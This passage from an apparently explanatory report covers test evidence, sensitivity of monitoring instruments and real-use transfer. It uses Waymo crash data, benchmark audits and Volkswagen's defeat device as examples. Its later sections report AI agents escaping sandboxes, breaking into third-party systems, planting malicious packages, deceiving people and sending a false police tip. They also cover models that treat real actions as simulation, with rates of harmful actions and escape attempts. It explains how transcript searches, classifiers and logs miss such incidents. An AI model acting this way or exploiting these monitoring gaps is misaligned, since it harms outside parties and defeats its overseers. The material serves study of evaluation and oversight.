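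Even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on a system's failure rate. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor assumes the results are independent, the 99 per cent upper limit is 4.7 failures in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35 per cent probability that the results are positively correlated, the limit rises to 1 in 10.

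If we apply their formula to the vehicle example, small doubts have less effect. A 1 per cent belief in positive correlation raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 82 million. But with a 5 per cent belief, no number of failure-free miles can bring the assessor to 95 per cent confidence.

These are worst cases, because the method assumes that the assessor's doubts take the form that reduces confidence the most. A reasonable assessor may be more confident than the guaranteed minimum. The decline also doesn't occur if the system might be free of faults, as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be. A few isolated failures can even help in the long run, because they show that the results are not perfectly correlated, although each failure means the system needs many more successful tests. The practical remedy is to look for evidence against the pessimistic explanations,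 for example by varying the test conditions and checking the equipment.

### What the driverless road record has settled

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly as many as RAND's 275 million. Its cars drove them in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The larger totals below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

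| Outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Crashes that injured a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
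| Head-on crashes with an airbag deployment | 9 | 13 | Not statistically significant |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the differences in the first five rows. The injury estimate has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Waymo researchers that found an 80 per cent reduction after only 7.1 million miles. The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is less precise because it is based on about three events. With so few events, the expected number over that distance could be as high as nine, still about 85 per cent below the human figure.

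The record is less informative when Waymo divides it into smaller groups. Its cars had no serious crashes in the Atlanta area, which the company lists as a 100 per cent reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo may well have been blameless, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include his death. A fleet as dangerous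 as the average driver would have one death or none over this distance about 21 per cent of the time. Waymo itself says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, since the same crashes often cause both. Waymo adds that its cars do not speed or drive drunk. It also simulated real fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These are reasons to expect fewer deaths, but nobody has yet measured a reduction in deaths on the road.

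An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, supports the broader finding. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the second figure as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction varied from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the Waymo rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, although the sample there was small.

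### Which human drivers to compare with

With so many miles on record, the main disagreement about injuries is over the human average used for comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that such a comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which newer human-driven cars also have.

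Insurance data weaken the argument about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for the whole driving population and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features. The newer cars were safer, but that accounts for little of the gap.

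Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive. They would match Waymo's rate only if they had fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. That seems like a large difference for sobriety and attention to explain, but the public data cannot rule it out. The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they would replace, while a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one has reason to want the stricter comparison.

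How researchers count crashes can matter as much as which drivers they choose. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, whereas people leave many crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles would normally have reached the police. For injuries, Waymo raises the human figure because US regulators estimate that people do not report 32 per cent of crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent.

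A mismatch of units can produce a larger error. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make its fleet look far worse than it is.

Waymo also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. The comparison excludes motorways and places with appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads Waymo has already mapped. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites. The 271 million miles on city streets provide little evidence about that problem.

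Phil Koopman, a vehicle-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the emphasis on totals. Infobae reports that he thinks dashboards like Waymo's can serve as public relations that play down unusual failures and traffic jams. A system with a low average can still have a rare but serious defect, and the total combines many versions of the software, so a fault introduced last month would hardly change it. Waymo says it relies on separate tests and a safety case to approve each new version.

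Researchers often cannot make even this comparison for other companies, because they need mileage to calculate a crash rate from crash reports. Waymo voluntarily publishes how far its cars travel without a driver, but its competitors do not have to.

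## How do we know that the instrument would have seen a failure?

Human drivers leave an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes unreported, so crash reports have a sensitivity of about 68 per cent. Waymo can use that estimate to correct for the missing crashes. Reports that an AI system passed its tests seldom estimate how many failures the tests would miss. If a tester records no failures in 10,000 runs, it may be because the system seldom fails or because the instrument seldom detects its failures.

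METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. METR worded this cautiously and promised a fuller update. But the announcement does not give the number of runs or the share of real hacks that the scan would have caught, so nobody outside METR can work out how reassuring the result is.

### How sensitivity changes a clean result

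Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the instrument registers a failure with probability s. A run then produces a recorded failure with probability s × p. After n runs without a recorded failure, the rule of three limits s × p to about 3/n, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate itself is:

p ≤ 3 / (s × n), approximately

Suppose the packing arm touches a dummy 10,000 times and the force gauge never reads above 100 newtons. If the gauge registers every excessive force, at most about 3 contacts in 10,000 exceed that limit. But if each excessive force lasts 3 milliseconds and the gauge takes a reading every 10 milliseconds, it will register only 30 per cent of them, and up to about 1 contact in 1,000 could exceed the limit.

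The engineer could make up for the slow gauge with about 33,000 contacts, because each one is another chance to record a peak. More contacts would not help if the gauge were in the gripper and the dangerous contact happened at the elbow. The gauge's sensitivity to that contact would be zero, and 3 divided by zero gives no limit. The engineer therefore has to estimate sensitivity separately for each way the failure could occur, because the average can be acceptable even when the instrument misses one kind completely.

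False alarms matter too, because an instrument can reach a sensitivity of 100 per cent by raising an alarm every time. Anthropic ran three of its cyberattack classifiers on transcripts of its July incidents, and all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably because the instructions describe an attack exercise. The classifiers would presumably also have triggered on a run that stayed inside its sandbox. They can stop a customer from using the model for an attack, but they would not help an evaluator tell an escape from a normal exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations because they flag so much.

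### Calibration against known failures

To find out how sensitive an instrument is, someone has to test it on known failures. An engineer can place a known weight on a force gauge or send marked packets past a network recorder. A laboratory can hide transcripts of known break-ins among ordinary ones and count how many its search finds.

Catching every known failure does not prove perfect sensitivity, especially if there were only a few. An instrument with sensitivity s catches k independent failures in a row with probability sᵏ. Setting sᵏ to 5 per cent and solving for s gives the lowest sensitivity reasonably compatible with a perfect score.

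| Known failures, all caught | 95 per cent lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A cautious tester would put this lower limit into the formula instead of assuming that s is 1. If the instrument catches all ten planted failures and then raises no alarm in 10,000 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4 in 10,000. Each of the two limits has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the combined result has at least 90 per cent confidence, not 95. The planted failures still make the result much more informative, because without them the tester would have no figure for s.

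### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's search in July covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant material. The search did not include a set of transcripts from other machines that also turned out to be online. One of these transcripts contained the January break-in, so the agent could not have found that incident.

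This was a failure of coverage, and it shared a cause with the incidents. The machines had been online because people were wrong about which ones were connected, and Anthropic then used its beliefs about connections to decide where to look. If network records existed for every machine, Anthropic could have used them to list the runs without relying on those beliefs.

The July search found three of the four incidents now known. By the same kind of calculation as in the table, that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 25 per cent. Even the observed rate of three out of four is biased upward, because those three incidents are known only because that search found them.

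After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking, records of training tasks, and logs of the helper agents that models start. Such a broad search largely removed the need to guess which machines were online.

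The wider search had two stages. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent of the total. Reading those at a minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found an incident only if both stages caught it, so its overall sensitivity is the product of the two stages' sensitivities. If each stage catches 90 per cent of the incidents that reach it, the search catches 81 per cent of all incidents.

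Anthropic already knew about four incidents when the scan began, so they can serve as a calibration test. The scan found all four again and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly describes the scan as what it took to find the incidents.

The search found all four incidents, which puts a lower limit of 47 per cent on its sensitivity. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise the limit to 65 per cent, but four of those runs attacked the same company in much the same way, so they are not independent tests.

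At a sensitivity of 47 per cent, the search would miss a single further incident 53 per cent of the time. If the misses were independent, it would miss both of two incidents 28 per cent of the time, and all of five only 4 per cent. On this pessimistic reading, Anthropic has good evidence that its archive doesn't contain another five incidents of the same kind, but the archive could easily contain one.

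The true sensitivity may be much higher than 47 per cent, since four cases are too few to support a higher limit, however good the search is. It may also be lower, because the calculation assumes that the unknown incidents resemble the known ones. All four known incidents came from cyber evaluations by the same outside partner, in runs that lasted many hours and left plenty of network addresses in the transcripts. A person or an earlier search had already found these incidents, and anyone designing the wider search could have had them in mind.

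An instrument's sensitivity can vary greatly even among these four. In another test, Anthropic took the safety classifier from its coding product, which can block an agent's individual actions, and ran it on three of the incidents. The classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow. Someone who calibrated the classifier on the Mythos 5 incident alone would have badly overestimated its chance of stopping the research model.

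In October, about a month after Anthropic published the result of the wider search, it disclosed further unauthorised actions, this time on US government websites. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to carry out example tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Mythos 5, trying to work out where a photograph was taken, found access tokens for a government property map and queried the map's server directly. Anthropic found these cases in evaluation transcripts too.

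They do not contradict the September result, which excluded only cases as severe as the four break-ins, but they show how easily a reader could infer too much from it. The models were apparently supposed to use the web in these tasks, so a sign of internet access would not have distinguished the transcripts from many harmless ones. Finding them depended on how the reviewer judged severity.

### How to test such a search

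Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag works badly as a check for rare incidents. Suppose people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no incidents. Even if they never overlooked one, the 95 per cent upper limit on the incident rate would be 1 in 1,000, which allows for as many as 472,000 missed incidents.

Planting known cases would be more informative, and Anthropic already has material for it. To study the Mythos 5 incident, it built a simulated capture-the-flag task in which that model took at least one severely harmful action in 123 of 150 runs (82 per cent). Anthropic could hide those 123 transcripts in the archive, along with simulated break-ins that involve other partners, shorter runs and ordinary office tasks, and see how many the search finds. The people who tune the search should not know which cases are planted.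 Simulated break-ins may differ from real ones, so this would not settle the question, but it would replace four similar cases with more than a hundred varied ones.

The Next Web points out that few developers could afford to search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it. A developer with a less sensitive search therefore has less to report, even if it has had as many incidents as a developer with a more sensitive one. Requiring developers to publish their search's sensitivity along with the number of incidents would at least make that difference visible.

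### Keeping a record that others can trust

Anthropic could search twice because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after six months, the record of the January incident would probably have been gone before anyone looked. A summary such as "no policy violations" would not have helped, because whoever wrote it would have been looking for something else.

Readers also need enough context to interpret raw data. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), which proposes a framework for judging evidence from test environments, gives the example of a complete record of contact forces with no calibration file. A reader can see when the signal rose but cannot tell how many newtons it represents, so the record cannot support a claim about safe contact. The paper also warns that a final report can mislead by leaving out failed scenarios, even if every record it includes is authentic.

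The system under test should not be able to change the record. In early July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the package service. An administrator can often edit or delete a machine's logs, so an empty log there would have been weak evidence that nothing had happened. A recorder on a separate machine avoids this problem if it receives a copy of the traffic and accepts no commands from the sandbox.

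A system can also spoil a record without intending to hide anything. Singh and colleagues describe a robot whose emergency stop is a software message that waits behind other messages in a blocked queue. If the robot's log entries go through the same queue, the log will have a gap at the moment investigators care about, so a gap should not count as a clean result. Singh and colleagues recommend auditing a log for missing entries and checking that it contains the quantities in the claim.

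### What different instruments can and cannot register

Every instrument covers some ways of failing and misses others. The table compares six kinds. The last column gives a calibration test for each.

| Instrument | What it registers | What it can miss | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network recorder | Traffic on the connections it monitors | Traffic by another route; the content of encrypted messages | Send marked traffic by every known route |
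| System log | Events that programmers chose to record | Events nobody thought to record; entries that an intruder deleted | Trigger known events and compare the log with a separate copy |
| Force or motion sensor | Force or movement at one place, at set intervals | Short peaks between readings; contact elsewhere on the machine | Apply known forces of realistic length in several places |
| Vehicle event recorder | Speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash | Near misses; impacts too gentle to trigger it | Compare its data with outside measurements in staged impacts |
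| Automated grader | Outputs that match its rules or its training examples | Harm in an unfamiliar form | Have people grade flagged and unflagged outputs |
| Monitor that reads a model's reasoning | Plans and doubts that the model writes down | Anything that affects the model's actions but does not appear in the text | Run it on known failures with different kinds of written reasoning |

A network recorder has an advantage over a transcript search for testing the claim that no traffic leaves a machine, because it measures that traffic directly. Its recordings are weaker evidence of what the traffic did. OpenAI's agents sent their requests through a service that also handled ordinary package downloads, so an investigator would also have needed the agents' transcripts to understand many of the packets.

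The same difficulty arises with machines that move. Singh and colleagues point out that packet records from a factory network do not show that the plant withstood an attack unless someone can link them to the state of the plant. For the packing arm, a recorder might confirm that the stop command arrived on time even though the arm kept pressing against a worker. The engineer also needs the force record, and the clocks on the light curtain and the arm have to agree. If the light curtain's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead of the arm's, a stop that took 0.6 seconds will appear to have taken 0.4, within the arm's limit of 0.5.

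Vehicle event recorders are good for reconstructing the crashes that trigger them. But a recorder triggered by a sudden change in speed may store nothing when a car hits a pedestrian, because the car can do so without slowing much. An empty recorder is therefore stronger evidence that the car hasn't hit a wall than that it hasn't hit a person. To count near misses, a developer needs continuous data from the car's cameras and other sensors, and has to define a near miss before searching for one.

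Anthropic used automated graders throughout its study of the incidents because they can process more text than any team of people. It designed the graders itself and read outputs they flagged, but it could not check all of their decisions by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. That is reasonable if the two sets of outputs are similar, but otherwise the grader may make more mistakes on one set, as in the earlier comparison of attack success rates.

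A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its actions can be misled by that account. Records of the actions themselves, such as commands and network traffic, provide a check independent of that account.

Two graders built on the same language model may fail on the same case, like the two perception systems in a car, while a grader and a network recorder are unlikely to fail together. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that developers need to evaluate a detector against labels that come from another source. If the detector produced the labels itself, the evaluation only measures how well it agrees with itself, and it can score perfectly while missing dangerous states.

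### Five ways an audit can produce its own result

Researchers also audit benchmarks, and those audits are instruments that can fail. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, studied a common kind in which researchers edit a benchmark's questions and check whether the scores change. Cosmetic edits, such as a new layout, should not affect the scores, while edits that change the point of the question should affect them on many benchmarks. Li and colleagues ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks with two small language models, using 200 questions from each benchmark, and recorded the faults they found in their own software.

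In one case, the edits never reached the model. The program was supposed to change the labels on the answer options. An older part of the software did this correctly, but the new scoring code wrote the question in a fixed format that left the labels unchanged. On two benchmarks, none of these edits had any effect. A reader would have seen stable scores and concluded that the benchmarks were robust to changes in labelling.

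The software also extracted the model's answers unreliably. It searched the free text for certain patterns, and on one combination of model and benchmark it could parse only 44 per cent of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. When an edit changed the style of the replies, it also changed how many the software could parse, so the score moved even if the answers were just as good.

The scoring also sometimes departed from what the benchmark was meant to measure. CrowS-Pairs presents two sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. The software treated that sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when it meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. In a version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the software listed the correct options first. A model that tended to choose options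 near the top of the list could therefore get a high score, and one early run scored a perfect 1.000.

The remaining scoring fault affected ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises hateful text. The software looked for the two possible answers among the 50 most probable next tokens. On most questions neither answer was there, so the software gave both answers the lowest possible score and defaulted to whichever was more common in the benchmark. As a result, cosmetic edits appeared to have exactly zero effect. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug themselves while fixing the fault that kept edits from reaching the model, and they found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

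A different fault affected the error bars. Each edited question is paired with its original, but the software resampled the two groups separately when it estimated the uncertainty. The evidence for the size of this problem is weaker, because it comes from an older run with another model and the researchers had no direct comparison of the results before and after the repair.

The last of the five mistakes was one of interpretation, so fixing the software could not correct it. The audit's main measure was the effect of meaningful edits divided by the effect of cosmetic ones, and a high ratio was read as a good result. That reading works for benchmarks where a meaningful edit should change a competent model's answer. But BBQ, the bias test discussed earlier, swaps one social group for another, and a fair model should give the same answer after the swap. One model's answers did not change at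 all, and its accuracy was 34 per cent, about what guessing among three options would give. The ratio could not show whether the benchmark had failed or the model was perfectly fair.

Li and colleagues then applied six checks to all ten combinations of model and benchmark. No combination qualified as confirmed evidence, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The study is therefore not evidence that the five benchmarks are bad. It establishes that each of these faults can occur in a real audit, and that several produced numbers plausible enough to publish. It doesn't show how common the faults are elsewhere, since it covers one piece of software and two small models.

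They recommend that auditors publish a history of the faults they found along with the final scores. For each fault, the history should give the original wrong number, the correction and how much the result changed. It should also say whether the fault was there from the start or was introduced by a repair, and include a test that fails on the old code. Anyone who later changes the software can rerun that test.

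## Does a result from a test hold in real use?

A large sample and a sensitive instrument can establish how a system behaved in a test, but it may behave differently in real use for three reasons. The conditions may differ, as when engineers test the packing arm with dry boxes and the customer packs wet ones. A simulator or test rig may leave out physics that matters, such as the way a rubber fingertip gives under load. Or the system may behave differently when it is being tested. Engineers can add wet boxes and model the fingertip better, but neither change would help if the arm's software detected the test and slowed the arm during it.

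### The test apparatus and its assumptions

Singh and colleagues offer a framework for the problems of conditions and physics. They use "sandbox" more broadly than OpenAI and Anthropic do, for any controlled environment with instruments in which people can test an AI system at limited risk. A simulator can be a sandbox, and so can a supervised trial in a real warehouse. They describe each one by eight parts:

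S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

The example is a warehouse robot with an arm, on a test stand. U is the system under test, here the robot's controller. E is the environment, which combines a software model of the warehouse with a real gripper and a real load. B is the boundary, made up of a separate network and a guarded work area. C covers everything the experimenters can vary, such as the positions of objects and the delays they inject. M measures forces and the timing of commands, and I is the means of intervening, a relay that trips if the force gets too high. A is the saved record, including the controller's version and the gripper's calibration. R is the remaining risk, which here includes contact with a person, because the experiment didn't represent one.

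A clean result from this apparatus means that the controller had a certain property in the scenarios the experimenters ran. Concluding from this that "the robot will not hurt anyone in the warehouse" requires six assumptions. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how each could fail.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The test represents the physical and digital effects that matter, such as contact and delay | The simulated gripper is softer than the real one |
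| Coverage | The scenarios include the events that matter in use | Nobody tried a late command while a hand was in the way |
| Observability | The instruments record what the claim depends on | A peak in force falls between two readings |
| Containment | The boundary limits the harm the test can do | A test command reaches a robot on the working floor |
| Transfer | There is good reason to extend the result to the place of use | The customer's floor slopes and the test floor was flat |
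| Governance | The right people review the record and keep the decision within its scope | A manager treats permission for a trial as permission to sell |

A containment failure can make a test result unreliable, as well as cause harm during the test. OpenAI's agents left their sandbox to look for solutions to the benchmark, and a score they obtained that way would have been weak evidence of their skill at finding security flaws.

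Writing the assumptions down helps engineers work out which one was wrong when a robot later fails. If the robot hits something only when its computer responds late, they know that the test misrepresented timing, and they can measure timing next. But the framework can't show that the list of scenarios is complete, and it produces grades instead of probabilities. Singh and colleagues graded families of test environments on how well they support claims about real use. None earned the top grade for realistic sensing, realistic machinery or evidence that simulated results carry over. The researchers based these grades on their own judgement of the literature, and a particular well-run test could do better.

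### From simulation to a supervised trial

The framework includes a hypothetical example of robot manipulation with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Singh and colleagues suppose that the model completes most of its tasks in simulation, and ask whether that shows it can safely share a workspace with people. They give no measured success rates.

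A model could pass a large simulated test and then make unsafe contact on a real robot. The simulated gripper may have tolerated errors that a real one would not, or the simulated clock may have been too regular. Someone may also have tampered with the model so that it misbehaves when it sees a particular object, and no test included that object. Running the same simulation another million times would not reveal any of these problems.

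Simulation lets engineers try thousands of layouts without physical risk and know the exact position of every object. They can also check the simulator against reality with a method called SIMPLER, which runs several control models on matching real and simulated tasks and compares how the models rank in each. If the rankings match, engineers have some reason to use the simulator to choose between models on those tasks. They still don't know the real contact forces, because the rankings could match even if every model made the real robot press twice as hard as the simulated one.

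Some newer simulators are learned models that generate video of what would happen next. The video can look convincing even when momentum passes between objects in impossible ways. The paper on one such system, Cosmos, reports physical inaccuracies in scenes with a lot of contact, which are the scenes a claim about safe contact depends on.

The next step is usually to run the robot's actual software in the simulated world, which exposes faults in how the software's parts work together. Hardware-in-the-loop testing then connects real devices, such as the controller and the gripper, while simulating the rest. Engineers can then measure delays they previously had to assume. If the arm moves at half a metre per second and the real controller sends its stop command 80 milliseconds later than the simulated one did, the arm travels another 4 centimetres towards the worker's hand.

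Real hardware also makes the test more dangerous. A late message that would only have corrupted a simulated position can now move a powered arm. Singh and colleagues want engineers to inject old and delayed commands at this stage, time the safety relay, and check that restarting the system doesn't restore unsafe control without warning. A good result still depends on the parts that are simulated. If a software model of the worker's hand has the wrong stiffness, using real electronics elsewhere in the test won't correct it.

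A supervised field trial replaces the remaining models with the actual workplace, although the robot has restricted authority and somebody stands ready to stop it. The trial can reveal things nobody thought to simulate, such as glare from a loading door or workers who reach across the arm to save time. But if the supervisor stops the arm 12 times and nobody is injured, the trial shows only that the robot and the supervisor together were safe. The record has to include each intervention, or a reader may conclude that the robot was safe on its own.

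A field trial can't replace the earlier stages either. It is usually too short for rare combinations of events to occur, and engineers may be unable to reproduce a software fault that wasn't logged. For the hypothetical robot, Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on contact, timing and deliberate attacks as weak, and the evidence that ordinary task results carry over as moderate. They conclude that the tests support a comparison of models on ordinary tasks under the paired conditions, but not a claim that people can safely work beside the robot.

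Software that only produces text is also often tested under conditions that differ from real use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers, so they can't account for how people interpret the answers and act on them. It recommends red-teaming in realistic settings to find failures, and field tests to learn how often those failures occur in regular use. It is a position paper, so it argues for these tests but doesn't measure how much better they predict harm.

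### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the standards in the laboratory. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, their software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants.

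The researchers whose measurements exposed this were not looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use cars sold in America to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work. The project was small, with a proposed budget of about $194,000, with several options, and an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

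ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes tests of three diesel cars between March and May 2013. Two used a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides and one used a trap that stores them. The team put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on set routes in California, chosen to cover varied driving conditions. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through tests at CARB's laboratory on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays still, so the team could compare the same car in the laboratory and on the road.

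*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results to ICCT in May 2014. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both kinds of exhaust treatment were affected, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, so a defect in one component is a poor explanation.

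Even so, the road measurements did not by themselves show why emissions were high. Hills, traffic and hot weather could raise emissions somewhat above a laboratory result without any cheating. CAFEE's timeline lists a voluntary recall in December 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to CARB that they had used a "defeat device" until 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, puts the number of cars affected at nearly half a million.

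The laboratory test had a likelihood ratio of about 1 (see the earlier section on sample size), because a clean car and a dirty car with the software would both almost certainly pass. Certifying another thousand cars the same way would have added no evidence. A few road trips provided far more because the dirty car could not pass them.

A simple formula describes such a system. Let b be the share of occasions on which the system treats its situation as a test. Its average failure rate is then:

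b × (failure rate when it treats the situation as a test) + (1 − b) × (failure rate otherwise)

For the Volkswagen cars, b was 1 in the laboratory and about 0 on the road. Laboratory tests therefore measured only the first rate, but the cars emitted at about the second rate on the road, where the public was exposed.

### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test environments often look artificial. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave better than it would in real use, as the cars did. It can also make the model behave worse, if the model infers that its actions can't hurt anyone.

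Anthropic's study of its 2026 incidents contains detailed evidence on the second possibility, but in these cases the models wrongly thought, or at least wrote, that they were in a simulation when they had reached the real internet. The researchers detected this mainly by reading the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 described the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72 per cent of the time, clearly called them real 1 per cent of the time, and did not say either way in the remaining cases. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in a similar exercise and never described its environment as simulated, but it assumed those systems were part of the exercise.

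Written reasoning can leave things out, so the researchers also interrupted the transcripts and asked the models questions, and the answers varied with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged that its actions might do real harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. Readings of the models' internal activity weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed, though the tools used for these readings can produce false explanations. A model may therefore notice that it is being tested without ever mentioning it.

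Researchers can learn more by changing a model's belief about whether its situation is real and observing how its behaviour changes. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents, after editing the evidence they could see. The internal research model stopped attacking within ten actions in 5.5 per cent of unedited restarts. It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

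Mythos 5 reacted differently. When it was restarted just before it committed to uploading its malicious package, signs that the internet was real raised the share of restarts in which it said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. It avoided that route altogether only when a line stated bluntly that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Evidence that the target was a real business made no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of restarts in which it touched the target from 69 to 23 per cent.

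These results show that no single correction for evaluation awareness works for every model, since the same change of belief stopped one model and barely affected another. The results are limited because words placed in a model's reasoning may act as an instruction as well as a belief, and because each restart began after the model had spent a long time on the task. That history affects what the model does next. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of restarts when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns came in between.

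### Anthropic's replication

Restarts show what a model does when it continues an existing transcript from partway through. To measure how often models would get into such trouble when starting from the beginning, Anthropic used the simulated hacking exercise mentioned earlier, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The table also covers Anthropic's simulated sandbox-escape tasks, which involved ordinary software work.

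| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary software work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

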